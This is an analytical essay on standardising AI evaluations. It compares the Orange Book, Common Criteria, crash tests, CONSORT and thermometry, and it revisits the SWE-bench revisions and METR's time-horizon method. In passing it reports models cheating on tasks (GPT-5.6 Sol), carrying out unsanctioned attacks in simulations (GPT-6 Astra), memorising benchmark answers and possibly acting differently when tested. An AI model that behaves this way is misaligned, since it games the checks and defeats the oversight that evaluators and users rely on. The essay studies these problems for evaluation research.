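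A standard may also give more reassurance than its tests justify. Apollo Research told NIST that when an evaluation fails to find a capability, the model may lack it or the experiment may be flawed, and it is hard to know which. An official pass would make that uncertainty easier to forget, particularly if the developer needed the pass to release its model. Requiring evaluators to state what their tests could have missed would help in a report, but a certificate that a model is safe leaves little room for such caveats.

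AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, took this view of certification in *Early lessons* (October 2024). It judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to provide confident assurance that a system is safe, but thought they could still check companies' claims, find weaknesses in safeguards and keep governments informed.

In the same post, AISI still called for a shared standard for risk and capability thresholds, and said it eventually wanted to define in advance which test results would count as crossing each one. It also described a form of preregistration, in which it writes down and reviews its tasks, baselines, scoring rules and planned analysis before it receives a model. It leaves the final prompts open because evaluators have to adapt them to the model. Preregistration limits evaluators' freedom to pick a flattering method after seeing the results, even when nobody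 knows what score would be dangerous.

AISI does not appear to have repeated or withdrawn its judgement on certification since then. In July 2026 it published a post on international best practice that also covered "open questions in AI measurement". In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. That finding compares the models under stated conditions and does not certify GPT-6 Astra as safe or unsafe. Anthropic took a similar view of the science in February 2026, writing that evaluations could not yet give decisive answers about its thresholds. AISI would also struggle to enforce a certificate because it cannot impose decisions on companies, as CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* points out.

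### Gaming and cost

Apollo Research warned NIST that developers who learn a red team's methods may optimise their models to pass its tests, perhaps unknowingly, without removing the underlying risk. Karnofsky describes a related effect inside companies, where staff who find a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording but ignore its purpose.

These are reasons to be careful about what a standard prescribes. It can specify how evaluators choose and check their tasks while keeping the tasks themselves secret. AISI, for example, tunes its prompts on one set of tasks and scores models on another. It also argues that evaluators need protections, such as guarantees that companies will not log their tests. Apollo Research recommends pairing benchmarks with red-teaming, which is harder to prepare for. Developers can still train on similar tasks, so secrecy probably delays the problem rather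 than solving it.

Small evaluators may also lack the resources to meet a standard. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) quotes Barnes's description of METR and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. They struggle to build benchmarks fast enough while also running the assessments that companies and governments ask for. A long list of compulsory checks would take time from this work and might leave evaluation to large firms and the developers.

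Apollo Research, a start-up when it wrote to NIST, expected the reverse. It argued that clear standards help small businesses compete on equal terms, make investment less risky and save companies from refitting their products when regulation arrives. Barnes also addressed cost by saying that a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a potentially dangerous model can reasonably spend a few percent of that on checking it. So the money exists, but a small evaluator benefits only if the developer or a government pays for its work.

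The burden can also vary with the stakes. AISI's 2024 plan has three tiers. The first is automated testing, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results suggest a worrying increase in capability, evaluators spend another one to two weeks on tailored prompts, new attacks and some expert testing. They move to full expert red-teaming, and perhaps an uplift study, only after a large jump in capability or further worrying results. This last tier can take several weeks. The plan depends on the automated tests not missing anything important, and AISI did not yet know how far it could rely on them.

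### The same dispute in interpretability

AI techniques change faster than committees can revise standards. If a new harness can triple a score within months, detailed instructions for the old one soon become useless or misleading. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who examine a neural network's internals to work out what algorithms it has learned, are having much the same argument about their own methods.

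*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of how a network performed the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their experimental methods differed too much for a direct comparison. A user who had to rely on one of the two original papers would have had no good way to choose between them.

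Small choices of method can have large effects in this field too. In one common experiment, researchers replace part of a network's internal activity and measure how much a behaviour recovers. Lan and colleagues imagine an audit of such an experiment on a model that flags possible heart attacks. The original researchers measure success by the probability the model gives to the label "urgent". When the auditors instead compare the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "non urgent", several parts of the network that had looked important have almost no effect, or a negative one. This hypothetical case illustrates how a rule about metrics could help before anyone has a full theory of the network.

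Lan and colleagues respond to the objection that their field is too young for standards and that standards might discourage exploration. They want to begin a process of open discussion and repeated drafts rather than impose a finished framework. Early drafts would have mistakes but would reveal where researchers disagree. If the field waits, the research may become too large and varied to organise afterwards.

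They also consider the objection that techniques change too quickly, and reply that some broad approaches last, much as good programming practice has outlived many programming tools. They propose living documents that researchers can challenge and update at any time, because official new editions of guidelines come out slowly. They want the rules to be minimal and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

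This proposal depends on a reviewing platform but does not test whether researchers would use it. The strongest part of its answer is the distinction between writing a standard and relying on it. Under the proposal, nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. AI evaluation has less time for this, because companies and regulators already act on its results, but evaluators can still try out a draft rule before a law depends on it.

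### Knowledge first, and the limits of the aviation analogy

A more basic objection is that the standards a field can have depend on what it knows about its subject. Biologists might like guarantees as firm as those in physics, but organisms are harder to predict than many physical systems. If the same is true of language models, agreeing on numbers and official vocabulary will not make them more predictable. On this view, evaluators should work on predicting what models do first and set standards as they learn how.

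This argument is persuasive for standards that require a prediction, such as a threshold above which a model is dangerous. It is less persuasive for other standards, because researchers need comparable and complete reports to learn what predicts what. Instruments and theories can improve together, as happened with thermometers, an example Weidinger and colleagues give. Evaluators also already know enough to require simple checks on graders.

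The objection does weaken Apollo Research's comparison with aviation. Engineers can describe much of what an aircraft will face with a few quantities, such as temperature, humidity, pressure and speed. Five quantities with ten settings each give 100,000 combinations, and engineers can interpolate between them. A prompt of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10^400 forms. Most would be gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. Users can also give the model new tools or fine-tune it.

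The two fields also often need different kinds of proof. An aircraft test shows that a machine works safely within stated limits. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability has to show that no prompt, tool or extra training would bring it out. Even a thousand failed attempts would not prove that, although a single success would prove that the model has the capability. In 2024 AISI called it an open scientific question how far evaluations could bring out a system's full capabilities, and said its own methods still needed a lot of work.

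Supporters of the analogy can reply that evaluators should still try to capture most of the variation, even if they cannot capture all. Evaluators can also limit their claims to specific conditions. Airlines do not fly aircraft outside their tested limits, and a developer could likewise restrict a model to certain users and tools, then test it under those restrictions. This works better for a model on a company's own servers than for one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download and alter. A standard can require evaluators to state the conditions their claim covers, but it cannot guarantee a general safety record like the one aviation built up over decades.

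### Which standards the case supports

The five premises make a good case for adopting shared terms and reporting rules now, because such rules make results easier to compare and are fairly easy to change. The premises also support modest rules of method, such as preregistration and basic checks on graders, and rules that protect evaluators' independence from developers. These measures limit the freedom to choose a method that gives flattering results, and they can be adopted before anyone knows which score is dangerous.

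The case for early standards does not support a universal pass mark for safety or a certificate that a model is safe. It also does not support a permanent list of approved tasks, because developers could train for them and new models would soon outgrow them. Thresholds can still be useful as triggers for caution, as when Anthropic added safeguards because it could no longer rule out the risk. A shared threshold would persuade companies that doubt the danger only if evaluators had tests that could show whether a model had crossed it.

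## What happened when other fields standardised testing early?

Critics fear that early standards will lock in the wrong method, give false assurance and cost too much. All three problems occurred after the US Department of Defense began grading the security of commercial computer systems in the 1980s. Car crash tests and reporting rules for research have a better record, although the conditions that helped them are often missing in AI.

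### The Orange Book

In the 1960s computers began to serve many users at once. The US armed forces wanted to keep secret files on machines that people without a security clearance could also use, but a government task force concluded in 1970 that no existing technology could do this safely. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces how military researchers then settled on a solution. A small core program, the security kernel, would check every request for data and be simple enough to analyse completely. The Bell–LaPadula model, named after its inventors, defined mathematically what the kernel had to enforce. Nobody could read files above their clearance, and no ordinary program could copy secret data into a file that less trusted people could read.

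By about 1980 experts broadly agreed on the problem, the design and the model, but they had much less practical experience. An ambitious attempt to build a kernel-based system had lost its funding in 1976, and most early projects to prove such software correct were never finished.

The Department of Defense turned this consensus into its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which it released in 1983 and issued in definitive form in 1985. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls that the book distilled what many researchers thought were the soundest proven practices, and that its classes explicitly covered stand-alone computers. The yearly counts of completed evaluations in Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) add up to 76, including repeat evaluations of some products.

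| Class | Main requirement, in brief | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control, with audit records and no leftover data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | The system enforces classification labels, whatever users want | 28 |
| B2 | The design follows a documented formal model of security | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
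| A1 | A proof that it does, made with approved software | 4 |

Each higher class required more security features or stronger evidence that they worked, and often both. The authors combined the two on purpose, so that buyers could specify both by asking for "B2". As a result, no class suited a simple product with very strong evidence that it worked, which observers abroad, especially in Britain, saw as a serious flaw.

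The evaluators also had trouble applying the wording of the criteria. An early draft named real systems as examples for each class, including IBM's security product RACF as a candidate for C2, but the final version left the examples out. In 1984 evaluators placed RACF in C1, apparently because a new file could still contain data from a deleted one. Evaluators and manufacturers argued over such questions in an online forum with more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant.

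Building and evaluating a highly secure system took so long that the product was often outdated when it reached the market. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a defence network, was evaluated for five years before it received an A1 rating in 1991. The manufacturer DEC conceived an A1 system in 1981 but began full field tests only in late 1989, when customers were moving from shared machines to individual workstations. DEC cancelled the system because the market was too small, according to Lipner, who made the decision. Honeywell's A1 system had sold fewer than 30 units. At the lower end of the scale, Microsoft's Windows NT held a C2 rating in 1996, but only for stand-alone machines with their floppy drives disabled.

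The Orange Book expected manufacturers to begin at C2 and work their way up. But commercial customers did not want the classification labels that B1 required, and in a military experiment, a message system based on Bell–LaPadula proved almost unusable. Lipner judges that the harm probably outweighed the good. He accepts that the features required for C2 are now common, but leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway.

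This history complicates the advice to wait until experts agree. Experts largely agreed in 1983, but their worst mistakes were about what customers wanted and where computing was going, and more discussion among the same people might not have corrected them. Trying the draft on a dozen real products could at least have shown which definitions were disputed.

### The Common Criteria and the gap between certified and secure

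European governments had meanwhile written their own criteria, so a manufacturer might have to pay for two evaluations of one product. At the end of the 1990s the Common Criteria replaced both schemes. Under the new criteria, the manufacturer states what the product does to protect its users, often using a template for that type of product. It separately chooses an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), which sets how closely a laboratory examines those claims.

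A certificate therefore means that the product met its manufacturer's claims. *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, notes that this does not by itself make a product secure. If a laboratory found a flaw in a feature, the manufacturer could even remove that feature from the evaluation. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) mentions a version of Windows that received an EAL4 certificate on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.

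Evaluations remained slow and expensive. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, put an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. Laboratories told GAO that manufacturers needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin. Ten of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products said the listed versions were not the most current.

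The US programme also ran short of qualified people. In the 2005 fiscal year it lost about ten of the validators who check laboratories' results, and training a replacement typically took one to two years. Over roughly four years, the number of products in evaluation had risen from about 20 to 142.

Evaluation did improve products. US officials told GAO that nearly every evaluation uncovered flaws and that the average one led to two or three fixes. Shostack's *Common Criteria* quotes a programme representative as saying that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products and that every evaluated product had been approved. A 100% pass rate could mean that manufacturers repaired whatever the laboratories found, or that the test was too easy. The programme could not tell which, because it had never collected the laboratories' records, which nondisclosure agreements protected. Jonathan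 Shapiro, a computer scientist and prominent critic, says in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluation has some benefit but is not cost-effective.

Janovsky and colleagues later supplied some of the missing evidence by collecting 5,356 certificates and matching the products to a public US database of security flaws. They found at least one known flaw for 362 certificates, and 59% of the flaws became public after certification. One manufacturer took three years to fix three flaws that had been public before its product was certified.

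Products with a higher EAL tended to have moderately less severe flaws on average (a correlation of −0.28), but EAL had almost no relationship with the number of flaws (−0.02). The matching method was right in 89% of the cases the team checked, but it cannot find flaws that nobody reported. The team left smart cards out of this analysis because smart card makers seldom use the database. Researchers may look harder for flaws in products that protect valuable data, so certification may prevent more flaws than these figures suggest. Even so, a buyer who wants a product with fewer known flaws learns almost nothing from its EAL.

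Certificates were also a poor guide when something went wrong. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw that let attackers work out secret keys made by certain certified chips. In June, EU governments received a memo that named two affected products and a company that had built them, but not the chips' manufacturer. Estonia used another chip from that manufacturer in its identity cards, which citizens also used to vote online. Its government learned of the danger only in early September, shortly before municipal elections.

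By 2005 some members of the Common Criteria had begun to question the process. According to Lipner, independent researchers had shown that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. The members eventually replaced much of the detailed examination with narrow lists of security features and tests of whether those features worked. In 2014, 31 years after the Orange Book's release, the US programme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems, the book's original purpose, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

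### The small-overlap crash test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, rates cars so that buyers can compare their safety. By 2012, nearly every new car did well in the frontal crash tests that IIHS and the federal government ran. Frontal crashes still killed more than 10,000 people a year, as the institute's president points out in InvestorPlace's *Luxury Cars Don’t Score So Hot on New Frontal Crash Test*.

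One major cause was the small-overlap crash, in which only a front corner of the car hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle. The institute estimated that these made up nearly a quarter of frontal crashes with serious or fatal injuries to people in the front seats (Insurance Journal, 2012). A car's main crumple zones, which fold to absorb the energy of a crash, do little in such a collision, so the force goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the wall between the engine and the driver.

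In the new test, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour strikes a rigid barrier with 25% of its front, on the driver's side. A belted dummy sits in the driver's seat. The first ratings covered 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars from the 2012 model year (Claims Journal, 2012).

| Rating | Cars |
|---|---|
| Good | Acura TL, Volvo S60 |
| Acceptable | Infiniti G |
| Marginal | Acura TSX, BMW 3 Series, Lincoln MKZ, Volkswagen CC |
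| Poor | Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Lexus IS 250/350, Audi A4, Lexus ES 350 |

Eight of the 11 luxury cars tested did badly in a new frontal crash test that differed from the familiar ones mainly in how much of the front hit the barrier. Buyers might have expected such cars to have the latest safety technology, as WGBH's *Luxury cars do poorly in new type of crash test* (2012) remarks. The cars most likely did badly because manufacturers had strengthened the parts that mattered in existing tests. Manufacturers need not have cheated, since engineers with a limited budget naturally work on what someone measures. The sample was small and came from one part of the market, but it showed that a good score in one kind of frontal crash did not guarantee protection in another.

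IIHS still considered its older tests useful after it introduced a new one. According to Autobytel's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 are first with top ratings*, the institute said cars that met the existing criteria still offered outstanding protection in most crashes. For 2013, it kept those criteria for its Top Safety Pick award and added a higher award for cars that also did well in the new test. Buyers could still compare new cars with old ones, and manufacturers had a reason to improve their designs.

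IIHS could make this change without waiting for the government, but this left buyers with two rating systems that covered different crashes. The federal five-star programme did not include the small-overlap test, and Edmunds' *New crash test shakes up car safety ratings* reports that, according to IIHS, the only others running it in the US or Europe were some carmakers.

### CONSORT and the TOP Guidelines

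Medical researchers used randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, long before they standardised how to report them. Readers often could not tell from a paper how well the researchers had run the trial. The Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT) is a checklist of what a paper should disclose about a trial's design, conduct and outcomes.

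A reporting checklist is fairly easy to extend. In 2020, CONSORT-AI added 14 items for trials of medical AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts rules from several fields to uplift studies. Researchers must now also report details such as which version of an algorithm they used and how people worked with it, but they didn't have to invent a new kind of trial.

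The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) Guidelines appeared in 2015, when large replication projects in psychology had reproduced fewer than half of the findings they tested. They set out openness policies that journals can adopt, such as requiring authors to share data and code. The Center for Open Science published a revised version in 2025.

Such requirements seem to help. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research from 2026 in which journals that required data sharing published more reproducible results. The comparison was not an experiment, so part of the difference may arise because careful researchers choose stricter journals. Problems also remain in the social and behavioural sciences, where only about a third of reanalyses closely matched the original results and only about half of published claims held up with new data.

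Better reporting doesn't prove that the research itself is better. Another 2026 study cited in *Principles and Guidelines* found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, in fields that already required authors to share data and code. Sharing lets other people find errors but doesn't stop authors from making them. Similarly, a medical team could satisfy a reporting checklist by disclosing that 40% of participants dropped out and that staff could guess who would get the drug, but the trial would still be poor.

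### How far the lessons carry over to AI

The cases differ in what the standard fixed, who could revise it and whether anyone could check it against events outside the test.

| Standard | What it fixed | Who could revise it | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Features, design and proof | The US Department of Defense | Little until the late 1990s |
| Common Criteria | The examination of a manufacturer's claims | Member governments together | Public records of flaws, with many gaps |
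| Small-overlap test | A physical test | IIHS alone | Deaths and injuries in real crashes |
| CONSORT and TOP | Reports and the sharing of data | Their authors, while journals chose whether to adopt them | Reanalyses and replications |

Fixing a method can be reasonable. The crash test specifies the speed, barrier and overlap in detail, which makes the ratings comparable. But IIHS fixed only the test and left the design of the car to manufacturers. It could also use crash records to find what the test missed. The Orange Book fixed much of the product's design, and for years its authors had little evidence of whether the resulting systems were harder to attack.

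IIHS could revise its tests faster because it controlled them alone. The Orange Book was also controlled by a single organisation, but it still failed. Its evaluators issued new interpretations, which manufacturers found opaque and one-sided. The Common Criteria saved companies from duplicate evaluations, but many governments then had to agree on any change.

Computer security is an imperfect precedent for AI because evaluators could compare an operating system with its written design, whereas no comparable document lists what a language model can do. AI evaluators therefore have to rely much more on tests of the model's behaviour. They can run many of these tests automatically within days, which makes the Orange Book's delays avoidable, but the results may go out of date much sooner. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become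 misleading within days or weeks as developers change a model or the software around it. They recommend that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for grading how thoroughly an auditor could verify a company's claims. The Common Criteria's levels had a similar purpose but were only weakly related to the number of known flaws. This suggests a risk that customers will read a high AI Assurance Level as a measure of how safe the model is rather than how closely it was examined.

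Crash testers have an advantage over AI evaluators because a car cannot recognise a crash test and behave differently, as a language model might. They can also buy the cars they want to test, whereas an evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. The greatest difference is in the evidence available from outside the tests. IIHS learned from thousands of road deaths a year that its tests were incomplete. AI evaluators can collect similar evidence about common failures, such as faulty code or bad medical advice, but they hope never to have it for catastrophic misuse. Brundage and colleagues note that in many other industries independent scrutiny began only after major disasters.

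AI developers can copy CONSORT more easily, but they can publish results on their own websites, whereas a medical journal can refuse a paper that omits required details. Full disclosure may also be unwise if it would let developers train on the test or help someone misuse a model. Even a complete report may not let others repeat the work. Doctors can usually obtain the same drug again, but a company may change or withdraw a model that only it can run. Other researchers then depend on the original team's logs, prompts and metadata, as *Principles and Guidelines* points out.

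## How do standards and evaluations change each other?

Any AI evaluation standard that people write now will contain mistakes, and evaluators will find most of them by using it. The correction works in five steps:

1. Evaluators adopt a provisional standard, which makes their results comparable.
2. A comparison turns up an anomaly, such as two teams reporting different scores for the same model.
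3. Evaluators look for the cause.
4. The people who maintain the standard revise it.
5. Evaluators re-score old results under the new version, or withdraw them.

Suppose two teams give one model the 500 biology questions and get 81% and 74%. The gap would be unsurprising if each team had chosen its own prompts and settings, but both followed the same written procedure and the gap is larger than chance should produce, so they compare records. They find that one team's grading program rejects "(A)" when the answer key has "A". They add a rule about acceptable answers and grade the saved answers again. The original procedure was too vague about grading, but without it the teams would have had no reason to look for a fault.

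### How thermometers improved without a correct one

Evaluators have no perfect test to check the others against. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, examines the same problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, an experimenter has to know the true temperature at each point, which requires a thermometer that someone has already checked.

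People first judged temperature by touch, which was good enough to show that liquid in a glass tube usually rises when things feel warmer. These early instruments had no numbered scale, but they were more consistent than touch, so people could use them to correct it. For example, the same lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand and cool to a warm one, but the liquid in the tube stands at the same height.

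To put numbers on a thermometer, instrument makers needed fixed points, meaning things that are always at the same temperature. Early proposals included melting butter and the air in deep cellars. Freezing and boiling water worked better, but experimenters then used thermometers to discover that the temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel and the way they heated it. In 1777, a Royal Society committee recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, which improved the fixed point.

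Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers that agree at two fixed points can still disagree between them. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type, reasoning that a type could not be right if its thermometers gave different readings at the same temperature. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities largely agreed. This was a reason to prefer air thermometers, but it did not prove that they were correct. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used thermodynamic theory to define temperature without reference to any one substance, and physicists used the theory to work out how far a real gas thermometer departs from that definition.

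Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People provisionally accept one stage of knowledge and build the next on it, and the later stage may end up correcting the earlier one. Because people cannot compare their measurements directly with the truth, they judge progress by whether the measurements become more consistent, more precise or better explained.

The history of temperature measurement is encouraging for AI evaluators. The one large reservation is that "coding ability" or "bias" may not be a single quantity with a good theory behind it, as temperature turned out to be. If they aren't, evaluators could make their tests agree more and more closely without learning what the scores mean.

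### What could serve as a fixed point

A benchmark is easiest to check at the ends of its scale, where a task's reference solution should pass and an empty answer should fail. Both checks have caught faults. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, and *One to More, More to One* (2026) excludes three tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro because their official solutions failed when an auditor reran the grader.

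The best candidate for a reference point in the middle of the scale is a model that stays the same. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run the identical file years later. Its score doesn't measure its absolute capability, but if the score changes between two versions of a test, the test or the harness caused the change. A model on a company's servers is a worse reference because the company can alter or withdraw it. Costa recommends that evaluators repeatedly test a panel of open-weight models. However, none of the 35 open-weight models in his record of 62 systems has a result on METR's time-horizon measure, one of the most widely cited measures of progress.

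Human performance is another reference point, but a less stable one, because it depends on who takes part, what tools they have and how much time they get. Costa therefore advises evaluators to specify all of these and to match the conditions for people and models.

Evidence from ordinary use could also lead evaluators to correct a test, as road deaths did for crash tests. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a case where monitoring shows that a model's code works but users misunderstand and misapply it. Evaluators would then add a test of whether people can read the code, which changes what they measure as well as how they measure it.

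### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, shows standards and evaluations changing each other several times. It is a benchmark, not a written standard, but developers used it as a common measure of programming ability. Each task comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in an open-source project. The model receives the issue and the old code and has to write a fix. The grader then runs hidden tests. Some should pass only after a correct fix, and others check that the fix has broken nothing else.

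| Test | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2023 | 2,294 | Original set, from 12 Python projects |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 | Developers screened out tasks that looked unfair |
| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | 1,865, of which 731 are public | Longer tasks, from 41 projects |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | October 2026 | 642 | Engineers repaired 391 of the public tasks and discarded 89 |

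The first revision began with the suspicion that SWE-bench made models look worse than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of an issue about a setting called "copy" that had no effect. To pass, the model's fix had to display a warning in the exact words the project's developers chose in a later discussion, which the model could not see.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them raised a serious objection. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original. Easier tasks could have produced the same rise, so OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty and found that scores had risen within those groups too. This supports its view that the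 screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

Companies soon reported Verified scores at most major launches. Epoch AI reviewed the set and was confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks had serious flaws. The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

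The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. The flawed tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, although the true share may be higher because the engineers did not audit the other 362. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* incorrectly presented 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. If those 82 were the only impossible tasks, a model could reach about 84% by skill alone, so the leading models had very little room left to improve.

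The audit also found evidence that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each one reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Unfair tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so a score of 80% can look plausible and still be wrong for both reasons.

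OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to resist contamination, partly by using private code from start-ups. For the public tasks, they chose projects with strong copyleft licences, which Scale Labs describes as a legal deterrent against using the code as training data. The best model at launch, GPT-5, solved 23.3%.

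Eight months later the best score on the public tasks was 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a case in which the instructions called for one space and the hidden test required two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement.

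Other researchers repaired the test. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours ruling on problems that AI agents had flagged. They repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. That is nearly twice as many as OpenAI's engineers had judged broken, though a usable task may still benefit from repair.

Each round found real faults, but unfair tests and vague descriptions turned up in all of them, probably because every version drew on the same kind of material. Developers write tests in the context of a long conversation with their colleagues, to check one particular fix rather than to recognise every correct solution. OpenAI concluded that experienced developers should write new tasks specifically for evaluation. That would be like switching from mercury thermometers to air thermometers, whereas the earlier revisions had mostly sorted good thermometers from bad ones.

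### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. In the method that METR introduced in 2025, researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *P*(*t*) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The unit is supposed to keep its meaning when METR replaces the tasks.

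METR released version 1.1 in January 2026. Costa took seven systems that had horizons under both versions and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those horizons. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the measured rate of progress unchanged. He found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, a model with four times another's horizon in the old version has about 5.3 times its horizon in the new one. Combining old and new results into one trend would therefore count part of the change in the test as progress in AI.

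Seven systems is a very small sample, and Costa treats the old horizons as exact, which they aren't. He estimates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems with similar noise and spread, or fewer if evaluators chose systems from across the range of scores.

In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A ten-hour estimate could fall to eight hours without any change in the model, so forecasters who use the January figures have to state that they did.

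METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol then exposed a problem that better curve-fitting cannot solve. Its estimate of the model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what the model could have done legitimately, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding these attempts could also bias the estimate, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Evaluators first have to decide what they want the horizon to measure, and a standard should record that decision before the next model's results arrive.

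A second, independent measure of time horizons would help in the way Regnault's comparisons did, but almost no such check exists at present. METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 main quantitative results in Costa's record, and he points out that results from the same set of tasks do not count as replications of each other.

### When the loop fails

Keeping tasks private slows the feedback between standards and evaluations because outsiders can't look for faults in tasks they can't see. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro covered the 731 public tasks but not the other 1,134. Publishing every task isn't a solution either, since SWE-bench Verified's public tasks ended up in training data. A maintainer could instead let a few outside auditors see the private tasks, and publish tasks after retiring them.

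Re-scoring is impossible if nobody kept the models' answers. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, shows how much re-scoring can change results. For 63 tasks, the researchers repaired the tests without changing the descriptions, then graded the same solutions again. The pass rate rose by 38.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and by 15.8 points, from 15.2% to 31.0%, for a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B. These tasks all needed repair, so the gains would be smaller across a whole benchmark. But the gains were so unequal that adding the same number of points to each old score would not have corrected them.

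Saved answers are useless when a revision changes the instructions or the harness, because the model might have answered differently. Evaluators have to run the model again, if it still exists and they can afford to. Training on the test can also hide the anomalies that would otherwise start an investigation, because a model that remembers the expected function name passes a test that unfairly requires it.

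Revising a test can also improve it while making its results harder to compare over time. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the answer from a project's history of changes. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 went from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The new test may well be fairer, but readers who saw only the two rankings could have mistaken the change for an improvement in Codex.

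Evaluators who repair a benchmark privately create the same confusion on a smaller scale. *One to More, More to One* uses its own selection of 618 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, while V2 has 642. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of that benchmark's 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI itself uses 484 and expects its exclusions to make little difference, but readers of the headline scores cannot know that unless the evaluator lists the missing tasks.

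### Rules for maintaining a standard

These failures suggest five rules. Every standard needs a version number, and every score should be reported with that number. Epoch AI already does this. When it overhauled its harness and token limits in February 2026, it moved to version 2.0.0, re-ran key models and removed older results from its default graph. It released minor fixes, which it did not expect to affect scores, as 2.0.1, 2.0.2 and 2.0.3.

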